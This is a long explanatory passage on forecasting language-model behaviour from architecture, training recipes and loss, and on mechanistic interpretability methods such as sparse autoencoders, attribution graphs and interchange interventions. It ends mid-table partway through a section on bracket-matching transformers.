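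A transformer that computes a very sensitive function is provably brittle. One such function is parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an even number of 1s and −1 if it contains an odd number. If the network is wide enough for its depth, even a tiny random change to its weights will, on long enough strings, shift its outputs by a mean squared distance of at least about 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0. Weights that compute parity exist, but they are isolated points among the possible weights, and training is unlikely to find one. Recurrent networks, which can carry the running answer forward in their hidden state, learn parity easily and continue to get it right on longer strings.

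Much of this theory is unfinished. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes that it is generally hard to prove how many layers a transformer needs for a given task.

### Writing out the steps

A language model can avoid the problem by writing down the running answer after each symbol. For the string 1011 it would write "odd, odd, even, odd". Each new word depends only on the previous word and the next symbol, so the sensitivity of each step no longer grows with the length of the string. The network also runs once for every token it writes, so longer strings get more computation even though the number of layers stays the same.

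Hahn and Rofin report that the brittleness disappears when a transformer has such a scratchpad, and *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) describes the brittleness as much reduced. The prediction from architecture is therefore about a model that has to answer at once. Whether it applies to a product also depends on whether the serving code and the harness let the model write out its reasoning.

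### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

A more general forecast concerns length generalisation, meaning success on inputs longer than any in training. It uses C-RASP, a small programming language related to the RASP language described earlier. A C-RASP program can count how many earlier positions meet some condition and compare the counts. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), transformers are guaranteed to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that C-RASP can express, under an idealised model of training. In practice, they tend to fail on tasks that C-RASP can't express.

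*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a forecast that a computer can make for regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. Its procedure decides whether any C-RASP program recognises a given regular language.

Two of the example languages look almost identical. One consists of strings built from the blocks *ab* and *aabb*, and the other uses *ab* and *bbaa*. The task is to track the current position in a block. A natural method is to keep a running balance, the number of *a*s so far minus the number of *b*s.

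In the first language, the beginnings *aabba* and *abaab* have running balances of 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 1, 2, 1. Both have a balance of 0 once, 1 three times and 2 once, so tallying the balances doesn't distinguish them. But the next letter after *aabba* may be *a* or *b*, while after *abaab* it must be *b*.

In the second language, the ambiguous balance is −1, which occurs after the first and third letters of *bbaa*. Here the tallies do distinguish the two positions. After the third letter, the balance has been −1 exactly twice as many times as it has been −2. After the first letter, it has been −1 one more than twice the number of times it has been −2. C-RASP programs can do more than compare these tallies, but Yang and colleagues' condition rules out every C-RASP program for the first language. Trained transformers handled longer strings in the second language but failed on them in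 the first.

Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 letters, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond 50 letters for languages that have a C-RASP program, but usually collapsed soon after 50 for the others. Whether a language has a C-RASP program predicted the results better than older classifications of the same languages did.

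For each language, the researchers chose the network size and settings that did best on the longest strings, and plotted the best run. The failures are more convincing because even the best run failed, but a success doesn't mean an ordinary training run would do as well. They also removed the network's direct information about positions and kept it from using the latest letter as a shortcut, to match the theory. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning* reports similar results for transformers with one common kind of position information, using an extended version of C-RASP. These networks are small and their tasks are exactly defined, and no comparable procedure exists for a request such as "summarise this contract".

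### What next-token training predicts

The training objective and data can be used to predict how ordinary language models behave. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted from the next-token objective that models would do better when the correct answer is probable, even if probability has no bearing on the task. GPT-4's trouble with counting 29 letters is an example. They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, and that the probability of the input would matter, but less than that of the answer.

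The prediction about answers follows from Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

Suppose a model is decoding a coded message and has two candidate readings. The correct one is an unusual sentence that fits the code with a probability of 0.9. The wrong one fits with a probability of only 0.1 but is 20 times as common. Multiplying each probability by the sentence's relative frequency gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the correct reading and 0.1 × 20 = 2 for the wrong one, so the model chooses the wrong one. If the model decoded perfectly, the wrong reading would have zero probability of fitting, and its frequency wouldn't matter. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected sentence frequency to affect the output wherever a model is imperfect.

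The researchers tested this with ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is common in online forums, where people use it to hide spoilers. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with less likely ones, then shuffled the words to get strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded rot-13 correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. It also did much better with rot-13 than with a shift of 2, which is no harder but about 60 times rarer online.

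Some of the errors were fluent. GPT-4 decoded a shift-12 encoding of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

| GPT-4's task | Easier case | Accuracy | Harder case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Probable answer | 51% | Improbable answer | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probable answer | 97% | Improbable answer | 53% |
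| Translating into Pig Latin | Common version | 42% | Rare version | 23% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | Probable input | 21% | Improbable input | 11% |

McCoy and colleagues predicted which case would be harder but not by how much, and they didn't claim that any of these tasks was impossible for a language model. They chose tasks on which they expected errors. A preference for likely answers isn't unique to next-token training, since a person decoding a long message might also guess the end of a familiar sentence. But GPT-4's trouble with shifting letters by 2 is harder to explain without the training data, because a person who knows how to shift them by 13 can also shift them by 2.

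These figures are now out of date. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did better, but it was still more accurate on probable cases and used fewer reasoning tokens on them. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 have had more training of that kind, and the original argument gives no way to predict how quickly such training should reduce the effect. The argument also applies only where a model still makes mistakes or needs a lot of reasoning, so it predicts less as models improve. Someone testing a current model could still use it to decide where to look for errors.

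### Forecasting the loss

Recipes allow more exact forecasts of the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the long first stage of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it after "I really like", and the model's loss is the average of such values over many tokens. This average is also called log-perplexity, and lower values are better.

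A standard formula relates the loss to the number of weights $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$E$ is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Researchers find the constants by training many smaller models and fitting a curve. A team at DeepMind did this in 2022 and got rounded values of $E$ = 1.69, $A$ = 406, $B$ = 411, $a$ = 0.34 and $b$ = 0.28. Others have since fitted somewhat different values, but these are adequate for an example.

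For a network with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, as in Llama 3 8B, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.174 + 0.084, or about 1.95. With 70 billion weights and the same data, the middle term falls to 0.083 and the loss to about 1.86. Meta's real models would have different losses, because the constants depend on the text and how it is split into tokens.

The forecast helps a developer decide whether a larger model is worth the money, but it gives very little information about what that model will be able to do. The typical probability given to the right token rises from about 14% to about 16%, and the formula doesn't show which tokens the model predicts better.

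### Why a loss forecast doesn't name abilities

An ability can appear with almost no effect on the loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication, and a model goes from giving those answers a probability of 1% to giving them 99%. Its average loss falls by only 0.0005. Small gains in accuracy per step can also matter a lot in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps without an error 12% of the time, while at 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time.

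In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that labs should use the loss to track progress and set shared safety limits. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't name any. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

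Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although the models improved enormously. Most of that progress came from later training, above all reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The loss doesn't measure the gains from this stage or from reasoning before answering.

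Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks the loss alone is a poor basis for safety limits. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces his comparison of the loss of OpenAI's models with an index that Anthropic calculates from many capability tests.

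| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Among these models, GPT-4.5 ranks first by loss but third on the index. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the index scores come from tests with different settings. Small differences may therefore mean little, but a gap of 15.5 points between two models with the same loss is harder to dismiss.

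Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, is an even cruder guide. It is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, or about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations for Llama 3 8B. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10<sup>26</sup>, and he credits rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there stressed the word "most", since the strongest Claude models may have used more. Kaplan's figures show that knowing a model's training compute leaves much about the model unknown, but they don't show that compute is unimportant.

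Changes to the training recipe also make forecasts of the loss less reliable. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The old trend implied a fall of less than 0.02 by November, while the new trend implies almost 0.12. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code, and one critic quoted by Mowshowitz suspects that the acceleration is partly an artefact. If the acceleration is real, a formula fitted under the old recipe could not have predicted it. Progress on capability measures did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital, and researchers disagree about why.

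*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for forecasting the test scores of AI agents. Some predict a score directly from compute or release date, and others first predict a general measure of ability. All six must be fitted to the scores of earlier models, so they combine facts about the recipe with behavioural evidence.

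### The same recipe with another seed

An otherwise complete training recipe may not determine a model's behaviour if it doesn't fix the random seed. In the best-known demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT, an early language model, 100 times on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

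All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor. A model can do well on the ordinary questions by saying that one sentence follows from another whenever they share most of their words, and the training examples seldom penalise this shortcut. The examples therefore left it to chance which rule a model learned, just as the lopsided network's examples left one weight at its starting value.

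BERT is tiny by current standards, so the size of that spread may not apply to today's models. They could still show such a spread, and developers can't train each of their largest models 100 times to rule it out. In newer work on small transformers, the seed affected how well Huang and colleagues' networks handled longer inputs, but not which method Gross and colleagues' networks learned.

Yang and colleagues trained each network from up to 1,000 different starting points, looking for five runs that were perfect on strings of the training length. The difference between languages inside and outside C-RASP persisted across those runs. The starting point may therefore determine whether a run succeeds without changing which tasks are hard. The recipe can be used to predict what such runs usually do, and the variation between runs shows how far to trust that prediction for any one of them.

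### Data against algorithm

Arvind Narayanan analysed Twitter's code for the Knight First Amendment Institute and wrote that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave much more alike than two models trained on different data with the same algorithm. His reason was that the data contain the patterns of user behaviour that a recommendation algorithm exploits.

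For inputs that resemble the training data, most of the evidence supports him. The same transformer code produces a chess player or a writer of English depending on the data, and GPT-4 tended to succeed with ciphers that are common on the internet and fail with rarer ones. Lillicrap and Kording similarly say that most of the information needed to specify a working model comes from the world.

Parity is a counterexample for inputs that differ from the training data. A recurrent network and a transformer that both learn parity from short strings can agree on short strings and disagree on long ones because their architectures differ. The distance network from the first section provides an example that can be checked by hand. Suppose every training pair puts the larger number first. The lopsided network learns to return 2 for (5, 3), and so does a simpler model that can only multiply each input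 by a weight and add the results. For (3, 5), the lopsided network returns 0.6 and the simpler model returns −2. The same network trained on pairs in both orders would return 2. On this input, switching from the lopsided network to the simpler model changes the answer by 2.6, while training the network on both orders changes it by only 1.4.

Those numbers depend on an arbitrary starting weight, so they show only that Narayanan's claim can fail. The claim also has no common scale for changes of data and changes of algorithm. Replacing English with chess records changes the data far more than replacing one collection of web pages with another, and adding reinforcement learning changes the algorithm far more than adjusting the learning rate. The claim is most useful for the systems Narayanan was writing about, where platforms apply similar ranking methods to very different records of user behaviour.

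## Mechanistic explanation and how it is tested

McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 copies of BERT learned different rules from the same training recipe, and researchers can't tell from the recipe which rule a given copy learned. They can find out by testing each copy on many questions, or by looking inside the network for the parts that produce its answers. The second approach is called mechanistic interpretability.

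### What counts as a mechanism

In philosophy of science, a mechanistic explanation describes a system's parts, what each part does, and how the parts are organised. The heart, for example, has muscle that contracts and valves that let blood through in only one direction, so the contractions push blood around the body. The same parts in a different arrangement would not pump. Philosophers sometimes describe this approach as "explaining why by explaining how", a phrase that Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote. They contrast it with citing a purpose, as in "the heart exists to circulate blood", and with citing a law, as in "the rod got longer because metals expand when heated". Mechanistically, the rod gets longer because its atoms vibrate more when hot, which increases the average distance between them.

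For neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four requirements. The examples of the pen and the cube are theirs.

| Requirement | What it means | An explanation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It concerns the network, not the software that picks tokens or calls tools | "The answer changed because someone raised the temperature" |
| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist in the system | "The pen fell off the desk because the aether pushed it" |
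| Causal-mechanistic | It goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps | "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong | "The network uses whichever parts it needs" |

The first requirement excludes explanations of whole products, such as Anthropic's postmortems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this exclusion is an accident of how the field developed, and that somebody should study the mechanisms of whole systems too.

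The ontic requirement is the hardest to check, because nobody can tell just by looking that a set of numbers stands for Texas. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents Texas if it carries information about whether the text is about Texas, the network uses that information, and the pattern can be wrong. To test the last condition, a researcher can copy the pattern into a run on a text about Ohio and see whether the network treats that text as about Texas.

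### Why a list of multiplications is not enough

The trace discussed earlier, a full record of the arithmetic behind one answer, seems to meet all four requirements. It concerns the network, every number in it is real, it has no gaps, and a single incorrect multiplication would refute it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place such a record at Marr's implementation level, where it is complete. In their account, the mechanisms that researchers look for belong to the algorithmic level, where an explanation must also state what the intermediate numbers represent.

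The statement "the tenth multiplication gave 9" is at the implementation level, and "this unit holds the sum of the first two inputs" is at the algorithmic level. The algorithmic statement can be false even if every number in the record is correct.

An explanation can predict a network's outputs and still be wrong about how the network produces them. A pocket calculator and a child doing long multiplication correctly get the same answer, but the calculator's wiring diagram doesn't explain how the child got it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer.

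### From activations to features

Researchers looking for mechanisms in a language model start by recording its activations on many texts. Interpreting each unit separately is difficult because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has units. A feature is a property that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations.

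Suppose two units have to represent three features, with these invented directions:

$$\text{Texas} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{music} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{cooking} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Multiplying each activation by the matching number in a feature's direction and adding the results gives the reading for that feature. A text about Texas alone gives activations of (1, 0), so the reading is 1 for Texas and −0.5 for both music and cooking. If the network treats negative readings as zero, only the Texas reading remains, which is correct. But a text about all three subjects gives activations of (0, 0), and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Someone who studied only the first unit would find that all three subjects affect it.

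To separate such features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations $x$, converts them into a much longer list of feature values $f$, and uses that list to produce a copy $\hat{x}$ of the original. A common version minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to represent each text with few active features. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

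### From features to a graph

A list of features doesn't show how they interact. To study these interactions, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used transcoders. A transcoder learns to reproduce what a layer computes from its input, rather than copying the layer's activations as a sparse autoencoder does. Replacing the units between a model's attention steps with transcoders produced a "replacement model" built from features. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts tested. The test used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which left out the easiest tokens.

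The researchers use the replacement to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features contributed to one output on one prompt. A feature's contribution to a later feature is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1.2. The graph also includes error nodes, which have no interpretation and stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce on that prompt. The researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model, so the graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved.

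Even for a short prompt, a graph can have millions of connections. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so researchers group similar features by hand to make a readable diagram. They hope to find a circuit in it, which is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

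### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. In one case, the model completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or "Dallas" and "Austin" might have appeared together so often in its training text that it skipped Texas.

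The attribution graph suggested that the model reached "Austin" in two ways. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". A direct path also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin".

A graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. They had already labelled and grouped the features, so the results couldn't influence the labels. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude answered with something other than a capital.

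In the most telling test, the researchers ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California". Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer. Strongly activating "California" might make a model produce Californian words in general, but only "Sacramento" also fits the request for a capital. The rest of the circuit therefore seems to have used California just as it had used Texas. When the replacement was not a US state, the researchers sometimes had to activate its features more strongly to change the answer.

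Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the researchers say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The experiment is good evidence for a two-step mechanism on this prompt, but it doesn't show how often Claude uses one or how much of the answer came from the direct path.

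### An interchange intervention by hand

The Texas swap resembles an interchange intervention, in which a researcher runs a network on one input and replaces some of its internal values with those from a run on another input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The question is whether the network adds the first two and then the third, as a person might.

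Two small networks show what the test adds to observing outputs. Each computes *a* + *b* + *c* by summing the values of two middle units. In network A, the first unit holds *a* + *b* and the second holds *c*. In network B, the first unit holds *a* and the second holds *b* + *c*. The networks give the same output for every input, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

| Run | Network A | Network B |
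|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 6 = 15 | 4 + 11 = 15 |
| (1, 2, 3), with the first unit's value copied from (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

If the first unit holds *a* + *b*, the copied value is 4 + 5 = 9, and adding the original *c* should give 12. Network A passes and network B fails.

One pair of inputs could agree by luck, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the proposed algorithm give the same output after the same swap:

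$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of pairs on which the outputs agree}}{\text{number of pairs tested}}$$

If *a*, *b* and *c* are whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs. Network A scores 100%. Network B outputs the new *a* plus the old *b* and *c*, which matches the prediction only when the two inputs have the same *b*, so it scores 10%. A wrong hypothesis can therefore score above zero, by an amount that depends on the task. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network with two true-or-false inputs that gives the right answer for all four combinations. It agrees with the proposed algorithm on 26 of 32 swaps, or 81.25%, although it doesn't implement that algorithm exactly.

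*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats a score of 100% as showing that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and any lower score as measuring how closely the algorithm approximates it. In large networks researchers can test only a sample of pairs, so even a perfect score leaves some doubt.

Interchange interventions can also explain why one model succeeds where another fails. Geiger and Lu's team trained BERT and an older kind of network to judge how two sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not" are logically related. BERT got 88% right and the older network 46%. The interventions showed that BERT partly followed the steps of a logical algorithm for the task, while the older network showed no sign of doing so. The researchers offered this as an answer to Lillicrap and Kording's doubts, though a partial match on an artificial task answers only some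 of them.

### Causal abstraction

The general theory behind the test is causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a complicated network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the definition in a form that covers most current methods. It needs three things:

1. A low-level model $\mathcal{L}$, here the network, and a high-level model $\mathcal{H}$, here the algorithm.
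2. An alignment, which assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of units in the network. The groups may not overlap, and some units may belong to none.
3. A translation $\tau$, which converts the values of each group into a value of its variable.

Now take an intervention $i$ on the network, such as forcing a unit to a certain value, and let $\omega(i)$ be the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every such intervention,

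$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

"Solve" means running the model and recording the values of all its variables. The equation therefore requires that intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as intervening on the algorithm directly. For the input (1, 2, 3), setting the first unit of network A to 9 leaves the second unit at 3 and gives an output of 12. Setting the algorithm's first sum to 9 gives the same three values.

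The translation matters when the network stores the algorithm's values in another form. If the first unit held twice the sum and its output weight were one half, the translation would halve the unit's value, and the algorithm would still be an abstraction of the network.

In a language model, the relevant value is usually spread over many units. To find it, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama calculates with things like months, freezes the network and searches for a small set of directions in its activations. Swapping values along these directions must give the outputs the algorithm predicts. This search makes the test usable on large models, but it also means that researchers choose the translation between algorithm and network because it makes the hypothesis pass.

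### Too many explanations can pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such tests single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two middle layers of three units each, which made it small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, a circuit's units could be labelled as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, which makes 45,543 explanations in all. They also found many explanations when they started from algorithms and looked for ways to map them onto the network. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and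 outputs 1 if either check succeeds. For the input (1, 0), both of the first algorithm's checks succeed but only one of the second's does, so their intermediate values differ. They found 159 ways to map one or other of these algorithms onto the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the middle layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. The problem also appeared in a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

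These numbers are a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument that if an explanation predicts a network's activations at every layer, it would be a miracle for it to be far from the truth. For the XOR network, such false but predictive explanations are common. This is probably partly because XOR has only four inputs, apart from a little added noise, so few interventions can expose a wrong explanation. The circuit test is also weak, because it checks only a circuit's outputs. A language model faces far more varied inputs, which should rule out more candidates. But Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why. *Evaluating Explanations* also mentions a disagreement outside their experiments, in which two research teams proposed mutually inconsistent mechanisms for the same model.

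One response is to stop expecting a single explanation. Physicists can describe a pendulum with either of two versions of classical mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, any explanation that lets people predict and control a network is good enough. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests for anyone who wants to know which algorithm the network really uses, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving out each component. They don't think choosing the simplest explanation will identify that algorithm, since an explanation with one extra unit is not obviously false.

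The practical response seems right for many purposes, but only where the rival explanations make the same predictions. Two proposed mechanisms that fit the same four inputs may predict different outputs for a fifth, in which case at most one of them can be right.

### When the translation does the work

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be, which can make the test too easy to pass. For example, network C also adds three numbers, but its three middle units just hold *a*, *b* and *c*. It adds all three in the last step and never computes *a* + *b* separately.

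A researcher could nonetheless group the first two units and let the translation add their values. Copying both units from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) then gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as predicted, and the score over all pairs of inputs is 100%. But the rival hypothesis, that the network adds *b* and *c* first, also scores 100% if the researcher groups the last two units and lets the translation add those instead.

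If a layer still contains all the information about the input, an unrestricted translation can recover the input from that layer, run almost any proposed algorithm itself, and write back activations that make the network give the predicted output. Passing the test would then show little more than that the network gives correct answers.

The usual remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as reading a value along a few directions, and to test them on pairs of inputs that weren't used to find them. This rules out the extreme case but not network C, because addition is itself a simple translation. Comparing rival hypotheses at several layers helps more. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) does this for GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer it compares five possibilities: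 the model has summed none of the numbers, one of the three possible pairs, or all three. If the hypothesis that the model has computed *a* + *b* passes the test at a layer where *a* and *b* are no longer available separately, the network has combined them.

Restricting the translation also requires an assumption about how networks store information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that no method can avoid such assumptions, and that researchers should therefore state them and treat them as open to refutation.

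Méloux and colleagues describe a related dispute about the interventions. Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can activate normally dormant pathways and so change the output through a mechanism the network doesn't ordinarily use. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network. That reply defends the explanation as a tool, but someone who asked why the network gave its original answer could still object.

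### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

If sparse autoencoders find the features that a model uses, those features should be useful for practical tasks such as detecting dangerous requests. The results have been disappointing. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A linear probe is a much simpler tool, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. The team scaled back its research on sparse autoencoders.

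One possible reason is that sparse autoencoders assume that features are directions and that few are active at once, which may not be true of everything a model represents. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, also point out that the same activations can be split into features in more than one way. Training a second autoencoder on the same model can produce different features.

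Lindsey and colleagues accept that probes may be enough once a researcher has a hypothesis, but argue that the hypothesis is often the hard part. When they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they expected it to improvise and find a rhyme only at the end of the line. The attribution graph instead contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the second line had begun. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led Claude to write a different line, ending in "habit". Someone who expected improvisation would have had no reason to train a probe for a planned rhyme at that point. (They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.)

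This is a good reason to use sparse autoencoders and transcoders for exploration, but it doesn't counter DeepMind's result. A team that wants to detect harmful requests already has its hypothesis, so it can use the better detector.

### Which conclusion each experiment supports

Hu and colleagues argue that the field still lacks a general logic for moving from experimental results to claims about mechanisms, and that researchers have been tempted to conclude more than their experiments showed. They set out five principles, along with a general warning that every result depends partly on how someone measured it. The principles separate questions that are easy to run together, and the Dallas case shows how:

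| Question | Evidence in the Dallas case |
|---|---|
| Are features the right things to study, as opposed to single units or whole layers? | The researchers chose features in advance, so this remains a hypothesis |
| Does the model use the information, or merely contain it? | Suppressing "Dallas" changes the answer |
| What does the component do? | Replacing "Texas" with "California" gives the capital of California |
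| How do the components depend on one another? | Suppressing "Dallas" weakens "Texas" but not "say a capital" |
| What stays the same under other conditions? | The swap also works with some other places, but the mechanism may differ in other models |

Probes cannot fully answer the second question. Suppose network A had a third unit that held *a* − *b* but had an output weight of zero. A probe could read the difference from that unit perfectly, even though the unit has no effect on any answer.

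Suppressing a component shows that it matters but not what it does, and the rest of the network may compensate. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one brain region stops the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that could function without the silenced one. Language models can show a similar effect, because later components sometimes compensate for an attention head that researchers have removed. A small drop in performance therefore doesn't prove that the head was unimportant. Replacing a value, as in the Texas swap, is more informative because the hypothesis predicts a particular new answer.

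Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a model kept roughly the same algorithm during training while the components that carried it out changed. They also cite evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders find different individual features within much the same set of directions. In such cases, an explanation that names particular features or heads may hold for only one version of a model, while a more abstract description of the algorithm may hold for several.

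## How well mechanisms predict behaviour on new inputs

Most of the experiments in the previous section test a mechanism by changing activations inside the network. Someone about to deploy a model instead wants to know what the unmodified network will do with inputs unlike any that people have tried. Knowing the mechanism helps only if it allows better predictions than the training recipe or the model's past scores.

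### Two rules that fit the same brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets are valid. Two rules fit the training examples. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point as the string is read from left to right.

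| String | Opening minus closing brackets, after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
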